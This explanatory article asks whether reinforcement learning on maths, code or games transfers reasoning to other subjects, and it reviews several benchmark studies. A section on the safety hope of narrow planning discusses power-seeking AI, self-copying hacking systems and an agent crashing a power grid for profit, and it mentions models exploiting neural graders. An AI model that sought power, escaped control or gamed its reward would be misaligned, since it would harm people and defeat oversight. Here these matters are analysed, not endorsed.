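# Transfer of reasoning and agentic skill from domain-specific reinforcement learning

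## What is domain-specific reinforcement learning, and why might it keep planning narrow?

Domain-specific reinforcement learning trains a system on tasks from a single subject or environment, such as mathematics or web shopping. As in all reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chat assistants and software agents.

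Transfer is a change that training in one domain causes in a model's performance on tasks outside it. The change can be positive or negative. Positive transfer is useful to developers because they can train a model on maths problems, which are easy to check, and improve it at other useful work, most of which is harder to check. It is less welcome to people who worry about losing control of AI systems. Some of them have hoped that an agent trained in one domain would plan only in that domain, and transfer makes that less likely.

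### Two stages of training

Developers first pretrain a network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of one). The text can be about any subject, from recipes to physics, so the resulting model can continue almost any kind of document. Researchers who study a later round of training call whatever model they start from the base model, though it has often already had some training in following instructions.

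Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and needs a source of scores. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can supply them by comparing the final answer with a known result or running the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its general base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on maths, coding and logic problems using only rule-based checks. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as graders for these problems because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, correctly answered 77.9% of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, on a single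 attempt, up from 15.6% at the start of training.

### One update, step by step

The algorithm behind that result is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO determines how training uses a score, whether the score comes from a verifiable check, as in RLVR, or from a neural grader, as it did for the DeepSeekMath model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, depends entirely on how the answer compares with others to the same prompt.

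Suppose the model writes eight independent answers to one maths problem, and the checker finds two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. (That figure divides by eight. The published formula leaves the choice open, and dividing by seven gives 0.463.) Each answer then gets its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

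A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then shifts the weights so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If a correct solution includes half a page of unproductive steps before it reaches the right approach, the update reinforces those steps as well as the algebra that solved the problem.

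The size of the push depends on how hard the problem was for the model:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
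| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The method strongly reinforces a rare success. Problems the model always or never solves contribute nothing to training, so the method can only build on what the model already does some of the time. When every attempt at a problem gets the same result, the formula alone would divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a maths agent with GRPO, adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantage is zero.

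The same arithmetic applies to agents, which act in many steps, observe the results and correct course. The program scores the whole episode at the end, and every action in it gets the episode's advantage. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way and encountered the case in the table's zero row. Their starting model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and extensive reinforcement learning left its success rate near zero. They had to train it on expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning could work.

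GRPO uses clipping and a KL penalty to keep updates from overshooting. For each token, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It clips this ratio, so with a limit of 0.2, a token from a correct answer is not reinforced further once it has become 20% more likely. The standard version also subtracts the KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy.

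No term in the update depends on the subject. The update uses a question, some answers, their rewards and the model's probabilities, and it changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. The KL penalty only weakly protects the model's other behaviour, because the training procedure computes it on answers to the training questions. It therefore restrains drift on maths problems but doesn't measure changes in how the model writes emails. DeepSeek gave it a coefficient of only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *AgentMath* omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

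The change won't necessarily spread to other domains. The weights that move most might matter only for algebra, and the formula doesn't show whether they do. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero contains evidence for both possibilities. The model learned to check its work, reconsider and try alternative approaches, none of which is specific to mathematics. But DeepSeek also attributed the model's limited performance at writing and open-domain question answering to the narrow focus on reasoning tasks.

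### Imitation, reinforcement and Pass@N

The other common way to train a model further is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written example answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with a single expression. For each token in each answer, both methods find the change in weights that would make the token more probable and multiply that change by a coefficient. In SFT, the answers come from a fixed collection and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the current model generates the answers and the coefficient follows the advantage, so it is negative for a bad answer.

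Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, and off-policy when the answers come from another source, including an older copy of the model. DeepSeek's researchers tested how much this matters by fine-tuning a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on its own correct answers in two ways. One procedure sampled all the answers from the starting model, and the other kept sampling from the current one. They performed about equally early on, when the current model still closely resembled the starting model, but the on-policy procedure later did clearly better. GRPO, which also penalises wrong answers, did better than either. Developers often combine SFT with reinforcement learning, and the finished DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, went through alternating rounds of both. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes each stage.

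When a score goes up after such training, the model may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Researchers distinguish these using Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.25 per attempt, it will get at least one of eight attempts right about 90% of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the single-attempt score doubles, but Pass@8 rises only from 90% to 99.6%. A large gain on single attempts with little change in Pass@N therefore suggests that the model has mainly become more reliable.

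*DeepSeekMath* found that, on two maths benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not raise Pass@N. The paper tentatively concludes that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, trained on questions it had already seen during fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that this choice of questions may explain the result. This is too little to support a general claim, but to the extent that the result holds, the content of the base model matters more than the subject of the later training.

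### What counts as planning

The safety hope is about planning. People use that word loosely, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives workable definitions. Carlsmith worries that a capable system with the wrong objectives might seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any objective. The argument applies only to systems that plan, and whose plans take account of what power would do for them.

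Carlsmith uses "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans to reach an objective, guided by a model of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He doesn't require the system to use any particular algorithm, only something close enough to this kind of thinking that one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it plans this way. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it uses plans to choose its own outputs in service of its own objectives. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that an agentic planner plans in all circumstances.

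A planner has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person could, and would use the same models to plan. A program can be skilled at planning and have no strategic awareness, as with AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which models only the game of Go.

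### Two versions of the hope

Carlsmith discusses specialization as one way to make such systems safer, which means building systems whose competence is "as narrow and specialized as possible". His example is a system skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy. He argues that such a system seems much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. He also briefly mentions that even a broadly competent system might do strategically aware planning only on some narrow set of inputs.

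These are different proposals, though it is easy to mistake them for a single hope that training an agent in one domain will keep its planning within that domain.

- **Narrow competence.** The system is good at one kind of work and bad at the rest. If it did form a plan that required deceiving its operators or breaking into a server, it would carry the plan out badly. Carlsmith's specialized systems are still strategically aware planners by assumption; what protects people is that they lack the other skills.
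- **Narrow planning.** The system may know a great deal about persuasion and computer security, but it pursues objectives through strategic plans only on certain inputs. Given a protein to design, it plans. Given an email to write, it writes the email.

If training on research problems also made the system a better hacker, that would be evidence against narrow competence but not against narrow planning, because a skill can spread without any objective spreading with it. Narrow planning fails if goal-directed behaviour appears on inputs where it wasn't supposed to operate. Most research on transfer measures benchmark scores, and an ordinary score in a new subject is little evidence of whether that has happened.

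Neither version would make a system harmless. Carlsmith points out that a system specialized in biology could design a virus, and one specialized in hacking could copy itself from machine to machine. He also gives several reasons to expect general systems to win out anyway.

### Where the intuition came from

When Carlsmith wrote, the most impressive products of reinforcement learning were game-playing systems, whose skill did not transfer to other tasks. AlphaZero began with random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separate network trained for each game. Each network received a board position and returned move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. AlphaZero processed no language, had no information about the world beyond the game, and could act only by choosing legal moves, however deep its search became.

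Drexler (2019) made a broader case for expecting AI to stay within bounds in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with its own task, with no need for a single general agent. Sotala (2020) briefly defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A reinforcement learning agent that works in separate episodes fits this definition. Drexler's favourite example is translation. An ideal translator would draw on psychology, history and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one piece of text into another. He describes two ways to keep a system to its task, which are to limit what it knows or to leave its knowledge broad and train it tightly on the task. The translator relies on the second, so it resembles the narrow-planning version.

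Drexler argues that a system with a short, bounded task gains nothing from acquiring resources or protecting its own future, so optimizing it for quality and efficiency should suppress "off-task modeling and planning" as well as off-task actions. This reasoning is sound where training penalizes wasted effort, but DeepSeek-style reinforcement learning penalizes very little of it. R1-Zero earned reward for correct answers in the right format, with no deduction for length, and its answers grew steadily longer over training. Optimization also can't suppress off-task planning that would appear only on inputs the training never included. Drexler never claimed that reinforcement learning is safe in itself, and warned that a system with free access to the internet and the objective of moving money into chosen accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a short position.

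Four years later, Drexler revisited his report in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*. He wrote that he had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services, but one general technology was instead translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions. He still thought his proposal was viable because general models are easy to adapt to focused roles. He was also reassured that they learn about the world from text, with little or no learning through action, so any later reinforcement learning can be small and aimed at particular tasks. But he conceded that general agents now looked more directly within reach than he had thought.

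*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) applies GRPO to Go, but unlike AlphaZero, it starts with a language model. Office and shopping agents also start as language models. Liu and colleagues observe that developers typically give generalist agents further training on a narrow slice of tasks and then deploy them far more widely. In their own experiments, the training domain could be as small as a simulated web shop or a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid. The model they trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant from Meta that could already discuss computer security or draft a persuasive letter.

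## Does training on maths, code or games improve reasoning in other subjects?

Reinforcement learning on maths alone often improves a language model's answers to questions about code and science. The gains are clearest in subjects that were probably common in the base model's pretraining data. These findings come from tests that grade answers to questions, so they are only weak evidence about whether a model can pursue a goal over many steps.

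AI developers reported such gains early in 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training mixed maths, coding and logic, so its results can't show what any one of them contributes. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral described training a model only on maths in one run and only on code in another. Each run improved the model at the subject it hadn't trained on. These companies were reporting on their own models, and their reports didn't establish how common transfer was or whether another kind of training would have worked as well.

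### Models that are good at maths

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a much broader check. They took more than 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that did well at maths after extra training in reasoning, and gave them twelve tests in three groups:

- Maths: the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.
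- Other reasoning: LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning problems) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists).
- Non-reasoning: CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following exact instructions) and HaluEval (telling facts from fabrications).

They concluded that most of the models that succeeded at maths failed to transfer their gains. For reasoning, their detailed results are more positive than that. Of nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), eight improved on the other reasoning tests by their measure, but all nine got worse on the non-reasoning tests. All six models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the other reasoning tests, and five improved on the non-reasoning tests.

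An average improvement can hide losses on individual benchmarks. SimpleRL-14B, which was trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning, rose from 15.3% to 37.9% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 49.2% to 39.1% on GPQA.

The audit's comparison is also uneven because the models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started as finished assistants, which already followed instructions well and so had more room to get worse, while all six reinforcement learning models started as base models. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, whereas SimpleRL-7B started at 47.4% and ended at 48.4%. The only reinforcement learning model that started with a high IFEval score, DAPO-Qwen-32B, dropped from 83.8% to 59.8%. It was also the only one of the six to get worse on the non-reasoning tests overall.

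### One base model, trained two ways

To remove this problem, Huan and colleagues trained the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for a correct final answer. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. They made two SFT models, one trained on solutions from the larger model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other on solutions from its non-thinking mode.

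The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | SFT (thinking) | SFT (non-thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
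| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning on maths improved every score. LiveCodeBench gives the best evidence that the training method mattered, because the reinforcement learning model gained 10.9 points while the scores of both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models fell. The gap was much smaller on GPQA, where the reinforcement learning model gained 15.1 points and the thinking SFT model gained 13.3, so what the model learned by imitating maths solutions also transferred to science.

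Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B scored 81.0% on LiveCodeBench with thinking turned on. Maths-only training closed about a fifth of the gap between the base model's score and 81.0%.

The researchers turned off the KL penalty, so it can't be why the reinforcement learning model kept its other skills. They also used a learning rate for SFT that was 50 times as high as the one for reinforcement learning. A higher learning rate makes each change to the weights larger, so some of the damage from SFT might come from these larger changes rather than from the source of the answers.

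### Problems with the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, and they average the results within each group of tests. The index is then a ratio of two averages:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on maths)

If maths scores improved, a positive index means that scores outside maths also rose on average, and an index of 100 means that their average relative gain matched that in maths. For example, the reinforcement learning model's relative gains on the four maths tests, in the order of the table, are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.76. Its relative gains on the other reasoning tests are 0.35 for GPQA, 0.37 for LiveCodeBench, 5.11 for ACPBench and 0.07 for HeadQA, which average 1.48. The index is therefore 100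 × 1.48 / 1.76, or 83.9 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

ACPBench supplies 87% of that second total because the base model did so badly on it. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15.0. The same test flatters SFT even more: the thinking SFT model has an index of 85.7 with ACPBench and −0.5 without it. (The paper prints 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for thinking SFT, which don't follow from its own formula and scores. It also prints an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

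The base model probably scored only 10.7% on ACPBench because it failed to give answers in a form the grader could read, since random guessing would score higher on any multiple-choice test with nine or fewer options. All three kinds of training fixed this about equally well, so the result is not evidence that maths training teaches planning. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, with thinking turned off, scored 64.3%, about the same as the three maths-trained models.

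The index has a similar problem with low maths scores, because it divides by the gain in maths. The raw scores are a much better guide to transfer. The non-thinking SFT model has the highest index of the three, at 741.5, mainly because it improved little at maths. Among the audited models, DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 18.7 points on GPQA and 24.0 on LiveCodeBench, but its index is only 15.8 because its AIME 2025 score rose more than ninefold from 3.7%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL has an index of 93.7, although it only went from 2.5% to 4.5% on GPQA and from 0.4% to 0.6% on LiveCodeBench.

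### Did SFT destroy other skills?

A lot of the SFT models' large losses on non-reasoning tests seems to come from failing to answer in the expected way, rather than from forgetting. Users of Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B can turn thinking on or off without changing the weights, so forgetting can't explain a difference in scores between the two modes. The model scored 70.7% on HaluEval with thinking off and 5.5% with thinking on. On IFEval, it scored 90.5% with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on.

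In one example, Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email, with an instruction to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The reinforcement learning model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model began by discussing what the user wanted, repeated itself for thousands of words, and never wrote the email. This failure is different from losing the ability to write an email. Even within maths, the thinking SFT model quadrupled its AIME 2024 score while getting slightly worse on OlympiadBench.

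The lower LiveCodeBench scores might be partly a matter of format too. The published results don't settle how much.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* gave a new explanation in the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. It now identifies on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. On this account, the SFT models did badly because they imitated another model's answers. The original comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning had varied both the source of the answers and the way the models learned from them.

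*ROSS* (2026) also fits the revised explanation. It uses supervised learning on a selection from a model's own answers. Training on answers to maths problems improved every code and instruction-following score that the researchers measured. Fine-tuning on the model's correct answers without this selection gave even larger gains on two code tests and one instruction-following test. So supervised learning from maths can transfer when the model learns from answers it wrote itself.

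Transfer from code to maths was less clear. After training on code with the same method, the model lost 1.77 points on AIME 2025 but gained 1.61 on AIME 2026 and 2.70 on another maths competition. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the AIME changes are too small to conclude much from.

### The subject that receives the training's benefits

The experiments so far ask what maths training does to other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, varied the training subject as well. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic grading in six domains:

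- maths
- code
- science
- logic, such as working out who lives in which house from a set of clues
- simulation, which means predicting a program's output or inferring its input without running it
- tabular, which means answering questions about tables

For each domain, they used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 3,000 problems. They also trained a copy of each model on all 18,000 problems together, then tested every copy in every domain.

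Scores in maths, code and science improved readily after training in other domains. Scores on logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The larger model showed the same pattern, with modest extra gains on tabular tasks. Mixed training did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better, though it used six times as many problems.

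Within each domain, training on other domains helped more with easier tests. It helped with MATH500 and with HumanEval, a test of simple programming, but much less with the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench. It barely helped with the hardest tests, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base model had read a lot of maths, code and science, so almost any training in reasoning could draw this knowledge out, whereas it had seen fewer logic puzzles and had less to draw on. They didn't vary the pretraining, so this is a hypothesis. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, to guard against the simplest alternative explanation, that the model was only learning to follow the test's instructions. However, for each run they reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests, which makes all the gains look somewhat larger than they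 would on fresh tests.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Separate GRPO runs on maths, science, logic and puzzles all raised its MATH500 score, with maths training helping most and puzzle training least. Training in other domains had some effect on its science score, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed without training on those tasks. The paper also suggests pretraining as the explanation. Both studies used Qwen models, so their agreement doesn't show that a model pretrained on different data would behave the same way.

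Comparing two finished models shows roughly how large the difference is. Guru-32B was trained on all six of Guru's domains, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B mostly on maths. Both started from the same base model, and Cheng and colleagues tested them with the same code and settings. The scores are again percentages.

| Test | Domain | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Guru-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | maths | 47.5 | 34.9 |
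| GPQA-Diamond | science | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| SuperGPQA | science | 46.1 | 43.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | code | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| HumanEval | code | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| HiTab | tabular | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle | logic | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The maths specialist beat the generalist on both science tests, even though the generalist had trained on science questions. The two models had different amounts and kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, but it suggests that training on a lot of maths can raise science scores more than training on a little science.

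The gap on Zebra Puzzle probably overstates the difference in logical ability. The test gives partial credit, so even a model that filled in the grid badly should get some cells right. The maths model's near-zero score suggests that it rarely gave an answer in the required form. Format problems can make transfer look too small as well as too large.

### Harder maths, and new abilities

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on either a broad mix of maths problems or a subset filtered for difficulty. The hard problems led to a better AIME 2024 score, 21.7% against 15.8%. But the model's best score during the run on HumanEval, a coding test, was 73.1%, compared with 82.3% for the broad mix, and its score collapsed after about 100 training steps. The hard set was slightly worse for one test on tables and slightly better for another. A developer who picks training problems only to maximize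 maths scores might therefore get less transfer.

The same paper used Pass@N to test whether training on a mix of domains had given the finished Guru models abilities that their base models lacked. On AIME, Guru-7B did better than its base model when each had a few attempts per problem, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts. This suggests that training mainly made the 7-billion-parameter model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. On Zebra Puzzle, both Guru models solved problems that their base models didn't solve even with many attempts.

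The domain that was hardest to improve by training on other domains was also the one where direct training seemed to add a new ability. The AIME result also changed with model size. Guru-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested. Cheng and colleagues caution that these curves depend on how randomly the model samples its answers, so a lead at many attempts isn't proof of a new ability.

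### Code, puzzles and games as training

Maths seems to be an unusually good subject to train on, at least for some models. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports separate reinforcement learning runs on maths, code and science for a small reasoning model. On code, the maths-only model scored 68.6% and the code-only model 70.8%. The gap was wider on maths, where the code-only model scored 79.2% and the maths-only model 83.1%. The developers concluded that code training generalized substantially less well. But the model had already been through supervised fine-tuning that emphasized maths, so the final scores show which run ended up better, not how much each run added.

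Training on code can still help with maths. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CodeThinker, a model trained to work out what programs will output. Its average score rose by 5.33 points on maths tests, without additional maths training, and by 6.70 points on the same kind of code task in Ruby and five other programming languages. The maths gain is smaller, as one would expect from a task less like the training, but more interesting because the answers have nothing to do with code.

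Games are less like ordinary schoolwork than maths or code, but training on them can improve maths scores. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) introduced a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, and found that training a model on the games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model by having it play against itself at Kuhn poker, a betting game with a three-card deck. The model then did better on maths tests, although its reinforcement learning had included no maths problems.

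It's less clear that these models applied something they learned from the games to maths. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers raised maths scores with random or even wrong rewards, or by training on a single example. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. If almost any reinforcement learning improves a Qwen model's maths, then an improvement after training on poker is only weak evidence that poker itself helped. A useful control would train the same model on the same games with random rewards. If its maths improved just as much, the content of the games would not explain the improvement.

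Results from other model families would also help, but the audit by Huan and colleagues includes only one Llama model trained by reinforcement learning. Maths training raised its MATH500 score from 13.1% to 24.3%, its GPQA score from 2.4% to 5.6% and its LiveCodeBench score from 0.2% to 0.5%. The GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores are too low to show whether Llama's reasoning transfers as Qwen's does.

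## When does the improvement fail to carry over?

Gains from reinforcement learning often don't carry over to questions that depend on specialist knowledge. The same maths training can help one base model and hurt another. A model can even stop using a good method when the puzzles it trained on get harder. But some of the largest measured gains and losses come from how a model formats its answers, and others may come from test questions the model had already seen.

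### Law, medicine and finance

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open-weight models, all trained with reinforcement learning, to their base models. They used four maths tests, seven coding tests and five tests of specialist knowledge: PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (checking a claim against a table). On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.08 points in maths and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge tests. Hu, Zhu and colleagues concluded that gains carry over between domains that use similar reasoning, such as maths and code, but can vanish in domains that use different reasoning.

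The average gain comes entirely from two of the 18 models, both from the Absolute Zero Reasoner project. Without them, the average change is −0.2 points inside the training domains and −3.7 outside. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own training domain.

Two of the base models had implausibly low scores. One got 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and its trained version got 76.8%. The other got 4.3% on TabFact, where every claim is either true or false and guessing would score about 50%, so that model must have mostly failed to give an answer the grader could read.

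Format can also exaggerate losses. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on maths and code, lost 26.41 points outside those domains, one of the largest losses. Its TabFact score fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, but a model that could no longer read tables would still score about 50% by guessing if it answered in the right format.

The average change also depends on weighting, because each test counts in proportion to its number of problems. Hu and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model as an example of failed transfer because its average score outside code fell by 23.31 points. The model improved on six of the nine tests outside code, including all four maths tests, but the average fell because its LegalBench score dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%.

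### Three runs from one model

The second half of *Breaking Barriers* is better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy with GRPO on 40,000 problems from one domain (maths, code or knowledge-intensive questions). Maths training raised maths scores by 3.13 points but lowered the other scores by 1.81. Code training raised code scores by 4.21 but lowered the other scores by 1.08. Knowledge training lowered knowledge scores by 3.10, and the 0.54 rise in the other scores was not statistically significant.

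The individual scores, in percent, show where these changes came from:

| Test | Domain | Before | After maths | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | maths | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 | maths | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | code | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval | code | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench | code | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
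| TabFact | knowledge | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench | knowledge | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| MedQA | knowledge | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench | knowledge | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Maths training raised six of the seven coding scores, by between 0.3 and 4.0 points. Code training did much less for maths, and its gain in coding itself was uneven, with a large rise on BigCodeBench and a large fall on HumanEval. Scores on TabFact and LegalBench hardly changed in any of the three runs, and scores on FinBench fell in all of them.

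Training on knowledge questions raised the model's reward on those questions by 71%, but the model did worse on knowledge tests afterward. Hu and colleagues suggest that law, medicine and finance share no common method, so practice at one does little for another. The model's size may be another reason. Its MedQA score was close to guessing before this training, so it probably had little medical knowledge that better reasoning could use.

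To check their explanation, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve a sample of tasks from every test and had GPT-4o label each step as planning, setting up, executing, verifying and so on. They used the Jeffreys divergence to measure how much the mix of steps differed between domains. The divergence is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all kinds of step, where p and q are the shares of that kind in the two domains, so identical mixes give zero. It was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. Maths and code are the closest pair, as the explanation requires. But by the same reasoning, maths training should help with knowledge questions noticeably more than code training does, and the three runs show no clear sign of that.

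Hu and colleagues also repeated the maths run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They emphasize that the gap between gains inside and outside maths was about the same as before, 5.06 points against 4.94. However, Llama's scores outside maths rose by a statistically significant 1.41 points. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, but its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Maths problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so it probably got better at working through multiple-choice questions and giving its answers properly.

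### The same maths problems, different results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the base model matters. (This is a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who built Guru.) They trained two models with 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 maths problems from the collection that Huan and colleagues had used. One was Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues had also trained. The other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already trained as an assistant.

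The table gives scores in percent before and after maths training. The first column of scores contains earlier results from Huan and colleagues.

| Test | Qwen, earlier study | Qwen, new study | Gemma, new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
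| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| ToolUse | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

In the new study, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside maths, though some of the changes were tiny. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 and Gemma on four. Cheng, Huang and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain doesn't reliably predict performance elsewhere, and they attribute the differences to the reasoning strategies each base model already favoured.

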